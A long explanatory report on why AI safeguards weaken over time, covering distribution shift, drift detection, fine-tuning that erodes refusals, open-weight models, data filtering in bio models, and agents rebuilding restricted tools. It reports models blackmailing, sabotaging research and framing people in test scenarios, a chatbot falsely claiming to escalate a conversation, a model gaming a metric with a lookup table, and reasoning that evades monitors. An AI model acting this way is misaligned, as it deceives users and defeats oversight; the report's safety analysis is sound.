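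Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that a gap in the training was largely responsible for this behaviour, after considering whether the training had accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, which had been enough for a chatbot. The researchers think that in the new setting the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

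The researchers then gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They counted the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Approximate amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
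| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations that advise a user about an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two kinds of training produced similar test scores but different results in a separate set of automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits. The model trained on advice did best in them, although it had seen only conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. Anthropic saw a similar result with a model it released, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model had trained on test-like scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than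 the later Claude Opus 4.5.

A developer can make a safeguard look effective by training the model on cases that resemble the test. The measured risk falls, while the risk in other settings stays much the same and becomes harder to detect. When the model is deployed in a new setting, the safeguard will appear to have weakened, although it never worked there.

More varied training data helped the model improve faster in the agent scenarios, even though it had never been trained to act as an agent. The researchers took ordinary conversations with harmful requests and added descriptions of tools the model did not need, as well as longer and more varied instructions. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers do not fully understand why some of these methods work,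 and say their audits can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

Other results are more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests, so the agents could check their progress. Developers have no such tests for a fault that first appears in a new setting.

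Lindsey (2026), who studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, is more pessimistic. Lindsey wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often carries over poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computer systems, so the concern was no longer limited to fictional scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carry over better than others, but neither they nor Lindsey offer a way to predict how far a particular safeguard will carry over, so a developer has to test it again in each new setting.

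Changes in a model can also weaken the safeguards around it. Some companies use software to check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an input shift for the monitoring software, because the text it reads contains less of the evidence it is meant to detect.

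### Detecting drift

Companies look for distribution shift, or drift, by comparing recent data with a sample from the time of release. The easiest comparison uses only the inputs. One common measure, the population stability index, adds up the following over all categories of input, where p is a category's share at release and q is its share now:

**(q − p) × ln(q / p)**

If the second language in the earlier example grew from 5% to 30% of all requests, the index would be 0.52. Banks have long used the index to check credit-scoring models, and they commonly treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

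However, the example was about harmful requests, which are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the mix of languages among harmless requests stays the same. The second language then grows from 5% to 5.025% of all requests. The index is about 0.000001, which is practically zero, even though the number of misses is two and a half times what it was.

A company could count blocked requests instead. Out of a million requests, the filter blocks 971 harmful ones at release and 926 after the shift. It also blocks about 9,990 harmless ones in both cases, so the total falls from 10,961 to 10,916. Random variation alone would commonly move the total by about 100. Even if the company noticed the fall, it might conclude that fewer people were making harmful requests.

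Comparing inputs can also raise a false alarm. Vela and colleagues found models that remained accurate for years while their data drifted, and concluded that a change in the data is not enough to show when a model needs checking. The direct method is to count the system's mistakes. For a filter, people can read a random sample of the requests it let through and label the harmful ones.

When harms are rare, this requires reviewing many requests. In a random sample of 10,000 requests that passed the filter, reviewers should expect to find about 0.3 harmful ones at release and 0.7 after the shift. They would probably find none at release and would have nearly an even chance of finding none after the shift. With 100,000 requests, the expected numbers are three and seven, and random variation could still hide the difference.

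OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. It cautioned that small differences in how these signs are measured can change the estimates significantly. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a small change in the measured failure rate might come from a change of reviewers.

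Low rates can still involve many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week. If the rate has stayed the same, at least 1.5 million people have such conversations each week.

Late labels add to the problem. An airline knows within hours whether it predicted a delay correctly, but a chatbot company may not learn for weeks, or ever, that a conversation harmed someone. Adler found that when Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely told him that it was passing the conversation on to OpenAI for review. Flagged conversations can also wait for review. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not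 keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. In the language example, the shift lets through 45 more harmful requests per million. If the service receives a million requests a day and labels take 60 days to arrive, about 2,700 more will get through before the company sees any labels from after the shift.

Companies can get more from a limited number of labels by choosing what to review. They can check each language, age group and conversation length separately, and sample more from the small groups. In the example, 1,000 known harmful requests in the second language would reveal the 20% miss rate even before that language became common. Reviewers can also concentrate on requests that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, but this will not find harmful requests that the filter scores as harmless.

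OpenAI supplements its measurements of real traffic with fixed sets of difficult conversations, which contain far more failures than a random sample would. Such a set makes it easier to compare two versions of a model, but its failure rate doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. It also goes out of date, because a set from 2025 contains the languages, topics and definitions of harm of that year. A filter can keep the same score on it while missing more of what people send now.

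## How long do safeguards last when the model itself is altered?

A safeguard can also weaken because someone changes the model. Businesses train chatbots further on their own data, developers replace old versions with new ones, and anyone can alter a model whose parameters are free to download. Some safeguards survive these changes much better than others. A little extra training can make a model less likely to refuse requests, but leaving knowledge out of a model is harder to undo, because an attacker must find that knowledge and train the model on it.

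### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a chatbot on its old letters so it writes in the firm's style. The training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like those in the examples more likely. Refusal training adjusted the same parameters earlier, so the new training can partly reverse it by accident.

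In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on public datasets of ordinary requests and helpful answers, then tested them with 330 harmful requests. After training on one of these datasets, Alpaca, the share of requests that drew the most harmful grade of answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Adding examples of refusals to the training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to about 20%. Deliberately removing GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals cost the researchers less than $0.20.

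Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The models might have forgotten their safety training, or training them to be helpful might have worked against training them to refuse. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether forgetting was the cause. They used harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

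The type of training data made a large difference. In the main experiment, general instructions from Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions trained on them, and programming instructions did so in 15 of 21. School maths problems weakened refusals in only three of 21, all based on the same model, and medical exam questions in none. Repeating the same training with different random settings also changed the compliance rates, typically by five percentage points and sometimes by as much as 26. A company therefore can't assume that its fine-tuned model is safe just because someone else's was.

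Light fine-tuning on instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of compliance with the harmful requests from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, an increase of about 50 to 80 times. The requests used no jailbreak, and the experiment measured only the model's own refusals. If a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, the developer's input and output filters may still catch some of what the model no longer refuses.

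Fine-tuning on maths problems may be less safe than these results suggest. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which presents a way to protect refusals during fine-tuning, reports that the same collection of maths problems substantially weakened the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B. Cao and colleagues found that the same model still refused nearly everything after maths training. Different training settings could explain the conflict, since Qi and colleagues found that larger adjustments and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage.

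To test whether fine-tuning had erased the models' distinction between harmful and harmless requests, Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal activity and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. Using activity at the end of the user's request, the classifier separated the two kinds of request as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the separation had typically shrunk to 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

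After fine-tuning, the model still contains the information that a request is harmful but refuses less often, so forgetting in this sense doesn't explain why. The experiment does not establish whether the change just before the answer causes the drop in refusals or only accompanies it. Because the information remains, a monitoring tool that reads the model's activity at the end of the request may keep working after fine-tuning. A company would need to test the tool on its own traffic, because the classifier was less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources, even in the original models.

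### Updates by the developer

Developers' own updates can also make a safeguard worse. OpenAI reported in its safety document for GPT-5.1 that the reasoning version did worse than its predecessor on self-harm prompts that included images, although its other results with images were generally about the same. In *GPT 5.5*, the newsletter writer thezvi points to a fall in OpenAI's test of resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 99.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. But the 99.8% may be the unusual result, because the older GPT-5.2 Thinking had scored 97.1% and thezvi considers 99.8% too high for a realistic test.

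Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts to two generations of models from four developers and had people rate the answers. The newer GPT and Claude models gave harmful answers more often than their predecessors, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models gave them less often. Claude was still the safest of the four families. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often, so some of the change may be a side effect of making them more willing to answer. The researchers work for Appen, a data vendor, and used a different number of raters in each round, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

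*The Moving Target*, an audit of three generations each of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models, covers 36,000 individual results on tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed between generations by much more than chance would explain, so a developer should not reuse an old model's score for its successor. The audit doesn't show that models are becoming less safe, because it measured the size of the changes in either direction. Updates can also bring large improvements, as OpenAI reported of its October 2025 update for sensitive conversations.

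Developers can look for regressions before releasing an update. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details and had the new model write a new final reply to each. Software then labelled the new replies. OpenAI cautions that the results describe one point in time, because both the traffic and OpenAI's methods of processing it change over time.

Retesting a model at each release depends on changes arriving as new versions. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* discusses models that would keep learning while people use them. Such a model could change after its safety tests without a new release to prompt retesting.

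### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can reverse a bad update or add a filter. Anthropic did both with Fable 5, which it withdrew and later restored with a new filter. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't do either to copies that people have already downloaded. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) opens with a warning from the International AI Safety Report that nobody can roll back all existing copies of such a model.

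People who download a model can run it without the developer's filters and fine-tune it. The developer can't see their conversations or ban them. The developer can publish a safer version, but anyone can keep using the old one. If nobody could repair the universal jailbreak in the first section's example, it would lead to 11 extra successes every year for as long as people kept making the same number of attempts with that model.

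Open release also has benefits, since it lets outside researchers study a model closely and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones (four to seven months in hacking ability, according to the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI), so researchers have been looking for safeguards that survive alteration.

### Removing dangerous material before training

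Data filtering is the main candidate for a safeguard that lasts when the model is altered. O'Brien and colleagues trained several text models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some with documents about dangerous biology removed. Their strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed 8% to 9% of the documents. A milder version used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and restore harmless ones. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of biological threats than the unfiltered ones but did as well in other subjects.

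The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (each a single adjustment of the parameters) on about 300 million tokens of text, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats either. The same fine-tuning quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous subjects.

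Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous facts that someone supplied. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood supplied passages and fine-tuning together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it, so a model that repeats it may add little risk.

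Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for scientific facts because they come from few documents, while a model can be abusive or try to comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge.

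Studies of biological models, which learn from DNA or proteins instead of text, found less durable protection. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to Evo 2, a DNA model. Evo 2's training data had left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. After less than an hour of further training on closely related species, using one chip, the model could predict an excluded species' sequences about as well as those of harmless DNA. It did much worse when the training species were more distant relatives, even after far more training.

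Wei, Siegel and Henderson also tested how well Evo 2 predicted the effects of mutations in viruses. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory results. Fine-tuning it for 29 hours on one chip raised this to 0.164, close to the result for a model that had seen viruses. But the researchers got 0.159 from the original Evo 2 without fine-tuning, by reading its internal activity. Evo 2 therefore already had some of the knowledge at release, and its low score made the filter look more effective than it was. Their paper, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describes a correlation of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable misuse.

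There is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare it with, so it is hard to know exactly how much ability the filter removed. To allow such a comparison, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models of five sizes both with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability, for less than $80 of computing even in the largest model. AISI, which took part in the study, calls the filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

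### What differs between the studies

The figures of 10,000 steps and $80 are in different units, so the larger number does not mean greater durability. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the 10,000 steps would cost about $50. The table uses their prices of $4 to $5 an hour for one AI chip, and the costs for Evo 2 are converted at $4 an hour.

| Study | Largest model attacked | Chip-hours | Computing cost | Data the attacker needs |
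|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text, 6.9 billion parameters | About 10 | About $50 | Specialist text |
| Wei and colleagues | DNA, 7 billion parameters | 0.7 to 29 | $3 to $116 | Public sequences |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins, 3 billion parameters | 12 to 20 | $47 to $79 | Public sequences |

The $50 figure covers 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as having resisted an attack of that length, so fully restoring the lost knowledge might cost more. Even so, the computing is cheap in all three cases.

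The larger difference is in the data. Anyone can download viral sequences from public databases, whereas the documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost their creators more than $200,000. The researchers think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable text and get help from experts, but they admit that nobody knows how good the text would have to be.

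How well filtering holds up also depends on the kind of knowledge removed. An answer about a laboratory technique may depend on a particular fact, while a DNA model learns patterns that closely related viruses share, so it can still learn some of the filtered information from the remaining data. But Maiwald and colleagues found that removing one group of viral families had little effect on predictions about the others, which suggests that a model learns each family mainly from that family's own data. They therefore see some promise in restricting access to the most dangerous sequences.

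Recovery also costs more for larger models. On one of Maiwald and colleagues' measures, it cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, $14 to $15 for one with 650 million, and $47 to $79 for one with 3 billion. If the cost rose in proportion to size from there, it would be roughly $5,000 to $8,000 for a model with 300 billion parameters. Many groups could afford that, although the estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested.

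Most biological AI models have no safeguards to remove. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports safeguards in only 1.4% of those that are not language models, compared with 95% of leading language models.

### The cost of undoing a safeguard

The durability of a safeguard is easier to compare across studies if it is expressed as a cost. Let C be the least an attacker would have to spend today on computing, data and skilled work to restore what the safeguard suppresses. Suppose that C halves every h years, and that the attacker's budget B stays the same. After t years, the cost is:

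**C × (1/2)^(t/h)**

It equals the budget when:

**t = h × log₂(C/B)**

Suppose a safeguard would cost $800,000 to undo, an attacker has $50,000, and the cost halves every year. These figures are invented. The cost falls to $400,000, $200,000, $100,000 and then $50,000, so the safeguard lasts four years. If the cost halves every six months, the safeguard lasts two years.

Doubling the initial cost of undoing the safeguard to $1.6 million adds only one year in this example, because the cost halves every year. A safeguard that costs less to undo than the attacker's budget provides no delay. One that costs $80 to undo would have to become 10,000 times as expensive to undo to last four years against an attacker with $50,000.

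None of these studies measured h. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that undoing data filtering has historically taken time and skill. AI agents that write and run code can now do more of this work, which would make the time and skill required fall faster.

The formula treats the cost as a single amount that falls smoothly, but parts of the cost can fall at different rates. If $60,000 of the $800,000 pays for data that never get cheaper, an attacker with $50,000 can never afford the attack. The cost can also drop suddenly if someone publishes the data or finds a cheaper method. Researchers can price only the attacks they try, so their estimates of C may be too high from the start.

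Safeguards can also fail in ways that don't involve this cost. A business can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data, and a user can put facts the model lacks into a prompt. Even if an attacker restores a model's ability, they may not be able to cause harm with it.

The formula also covers only one attacker at a time. Once someone has undone an open-weight model's safeguards, they can publish the altered copy, and anyone else can download it for almost nothing. The relevant budget is therefore that of the richest person or group willing to share the result, which may be much larger than a typical criminal's.

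## How does progress elsewhere change the risk of a system already in use?

A released model can become more dangerous even if nobody alters it and its safeguards still stop the same share of harmful attempts. Computing gets cheaper, software for running AI agents improves, and other developers publish models with similar abilities. In the first section's formula, these changes mostly raise N, the number of harmful attempts, and p, the chance that an attempt succeeds without safeguards.

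### More computing time for the same model

An AI agent can run a command, look at the result and try again, and it can continue for longer if it is allowed more tokens. Test-time compute is researchers' term for the computing a model uses while it works, as opposed to the computing used to train it.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in the summer of 2026, reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks needed up to 50 million. No model completed a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security firm Irregular, had also found that larger token budgets raised success rates.

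AISI summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long an expert would take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's collection in May 2026 would take an expert 12 hours.

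Even the larger budget of 50 million tokens is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a price of about $85 for a simulated attack that uses 100 million tokens of Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that rate, 50 million tokens cost about $43, and the smaller budget of 2.5 million costs about $2. A developer who tests a model with only the smaller budget therefore learns what an attacker could do for about $2.

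If a developer tested with too small a budget, its estimate of p was too low from the start. But p can also rise after release, because the price of tokens falls. Suppose one attempt at an attack costs $40 and succeeds 5% of the time. If the price falls to a tenth, $40 pays for ten attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, assuming the attempts are independent and the attacker can tell which one worked.

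More computing helps only with some tasks. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack. Cheaper tokens should therefore raise the risk of hacking more than the risk of bad medical advice.

The token budget needed for a fair test also keeps growing. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did.

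Better software around a model can have a similar effect. In October 2024, the UK AI Security Institute listed new agent frameworks, the programs that let a model use tools and work in steps, as a reason to test a model again. Agents can also change the risk of older, specialised tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), agents can already do some of the choosing and operating of biological design tools, and they may help users interpret the results. A novice may later be able to use an unchanged tool that required a trained biologist when it came out.

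Some gains that appear to come from progress elsewhere come from changes to the model itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The later version was the first model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who tracks risk only by a model's name would miss such a change.

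### Rebuilding restricted tools

Some developers try to prevent misuse by limiting who can use a tool. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk, criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and ways to verify that users meet those criteria. Such limits protect the public only while the people they exclude cannot get the same ability elsewhere.

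*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions. The researchers, from AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, chose a closed tool that designs molecules, whose name they withheld, and two public ones: ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures.

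The researchers gave each agent 12 hours, one AI chip, the original training data and either the abstract or the full text of the scientific paper. The agents had no internet access. Two ran on closed models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two on open-weight models (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8). Claude Fable 5 refused the task. The researchers compared each rebuilt tool with the original on one standard measure. The table gives the range of the four agents' average scores.

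| Tool | Is the original code public? | Score with the full paper, relative to the original | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed molecular design tool | No | 99% to 101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Yes | 77% to 110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Yes | No clear success | $31.24 |

An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because the agents were optimising for that one measure. On RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by building a lookup table of known proteins instead of a tool that generates new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but almost all of its proteins lacked a common structural feature. The time limit may have been too short for anyone to succeed, since RFdiffusion3's own training code also produced nothing usable in 12 hours on the same chip.

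The closed tool is the most relevant to access limits. The agents may have learned about the public tools during training, and an automated check found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN and 3 of 24 at the closed tool. But the closed tool was the simplest of the three, and its test measured only whether the molecules were valid, not whether they would work in a laboratory. The agents also received the training data, which an outsider might not have. The experiment therefore shows that agents can cheaply rebuild some functions of a restricted tool, but not that they can replace a complex and dangerous one.

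Publishing fewer details about the method may not help much. The agents' rebuilt versions of ProteinMPNN averaged 84.5% of the original's score from the abstract alone and 92.2% from the full paper, though memorisation may have narrowed the gap. Withholding the code is also becoming less effective for ordinary software. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes AI systems that rebuilt entire programs without the original source code. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that if people can reverse-engineer closed tools from limited public information, they may undermine safeguards against misuse.

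Agents can also make it easier to undo a safeguard on a public tool. Earlier experiments had shown that restoring the viral knowledge left out of the DNA model Evo 2 took little computing, but experts had done the work. In March 2026, someone who had co-written the GovAI analysis repeated this kind of experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. She had worked as an AI engineer but had no background in biology, and she finished in a weekend for about $760. The agent never refused or asked about her purpose.

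The altered model predicted the viruses in its new training data much better, but its improvement on similar viruses outside that data was not statistically significant. She also had published code that the original researchers lacked. GovAI considers the risk low because other public models already do better on some of the relevant tasks. But the experiment shows that someone without biological training can now attempt work that used to require it.

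Data may be harder to obtain than computing or programming skill. GovAI estimates that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. At that rate the cost would halve roughly every 14 months, which gives an idea of how short h in the previous section's formula could be. AlphaFold 2's training data cost about $12 billion and took decades to collect. If a harmful tool requires data that nobody has collected or released, better coding agents will not be enough to build it. GovAI thinks a lack of data is often the main obstacle but is not certain, because a small dataset might be enough for some narrow, dangerous task.

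### How far open-weight models are behind

An attacker may not need to rebuild anything if a similar model is free to download. AISI compared leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, four months after Claude Opus 4.6, and it matched that model on short tasks. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

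Other tests had similar results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, was also behind the leading American closed models in cybersecurity.

Even a lag of a few months matters when progress is fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months lets closed models complete tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those open-weight models can. The lag also may not stay this short. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open-weight models will do the same.

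Attackers who wait for open-weight models to catch up also save money. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of the open-weight models.

A developer's filters, bans and identity checks can therefore keep a new hacking ability from most criminals for a matter of months. AISI calls this preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses first. This time is less useful if defenders lack that access or are slow to act.

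### When marginal risk falls

As other tools catch up, a model's marginal risk falls. Anthropic made this kind of argument when the government suspended Fable 5, and it later built the idea into a rating scale. In July 2026, after restoring the model, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
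- **Breadth** is the number of different hacking tasks on which the same jailbreak works.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak. One that is already public gets the full score.

Assessors add up the scores and convert the total to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. They can raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 regardless of the other axes.

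Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Finding it today provides no gain, because every security scanner can detect it. The severity therefore falls to level 0, even though the model's output is essentially the same.

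The other axes can move in the opposite direction. A secret jailbreak becomes easy to discover once someone posts it, and better agents may reduce the effort needed to use it. A rating is therefore valid only for the date of the assessment, and a developer may need to raise or lower it later.

The same reasoning affects what the filters on Fable 5 are meant to block. Anthropic wants them to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. It is much less concerned about flaws that those models can find, because defenders benefit from finding and fixing them. As other models improve, they can find more flaws, which gives Anthropic a reason to let more requests through.

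A model with zero marginal risk can still be used to cause harm. If a company has never patched Log4Shell, an attacker can break into its systems with the model's help, even though a free scanner would have worked as well. The table gives an invented example in which a model's absolute risk rises while its marginal risk falls.

| | At release | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts per year | 1,000 | 2,000 |
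| Chance of success without safeguards | 2% | 4% |
| Share of attempts that the safeguards stop | 95% | 95% |
| Successes per year | 1 | 4 |
| Successes that other tools would have allowed anyway | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Successes that the model adds | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Four times as many attacks succeed with the model's help, but the number that depend on it has fallen by more than half.

Both measures leave out people who give up on this model and use another. In the second column, the safeguards stop 1,900 attempts. If half of the people who made them turn to an open-weight model without safeguards and 2% of those succeed, they add 19 successes to the four in the table. The developer's safeguards work as well as before, but they now prevent much less harm.

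### Do old dangers fade?

Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that time favours attackers. Today's models will be easy to jailbreak in 2035, as old models are now, but some of what they can do will be just as deadly, with biology as the main example. Developers can't undo the spread of a dangerous ability by making later models safer.

This argument is weaker for closed models, which a company can withdraw or repair. Mcmurchie partly accepts this and is more concerned about open-weight equivalents. How long the danger lasts also depends on the domain. The ability to find Log4Shell lost most of its value to attackers as organisations patched their software, but a software update can't make people immune to a pathogen.

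The main counterargument is that society can also improve its defences. These lower p in the formula, or D if they limit the damage. Suppose better tools raise an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 4%, but a new check at a later stage stops three quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded. The chance then falls to 1%, half of what it was at release, even though the model and its own safeguards haven't changed.

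Screening DNA orders is an example of such a check, and GovAI recommends that governments require companies that make DNA to do it. An attacker still has to obtain physical material, so screening can work against someone who used an old model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. It will need regular updates because AI can produce new designs that current screening misses. GovAI also supports restricting new datasets about dangerous pathogens to keep them from people who want to train a harmful tool, though this would not affect data that are already public.

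In cybersecurity, the same models help both attackers and defenders. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, so an agent that succeeds there may fail against a well-protected company. But Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, argues that better AI will not remove every weakness, because programs never perfectly specify what people want them to do, and modern software depends on systems owned by several organisations that don't share their code with one another. Saxe adds that even perfect code would not prevent all cyberattacks.

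Mcmurchie's argument is therefore most convincing for open-weight models with biological abilities, because developers can't recall them after release and new defences may take years to build. It is least convincing for known software flaws, which organisations can fix, though each fix protects only those who install it.

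## Why do human review and company procedures weaken?

Many safeguards depend on people. Reviewers read conversations that a filter has flagged, doctors check an AI system's prescriptions, and engineers confirm that a test machine has no internet connection. These people can become less careful, less skilled or more hurried even if the software doesn't change. The company may not notice, because the staff still carry out the procedure and record it as done.

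Suppose a filter stops 80% of harmful attempts and human reviewers catch 75% of the rest. Together they stop 95%, as in the first section's example. If the reviewers later catch only 50% of what reaches them, combined effectiveness falls to 90% and the residual risk doubles, even though the filter works as well as before.

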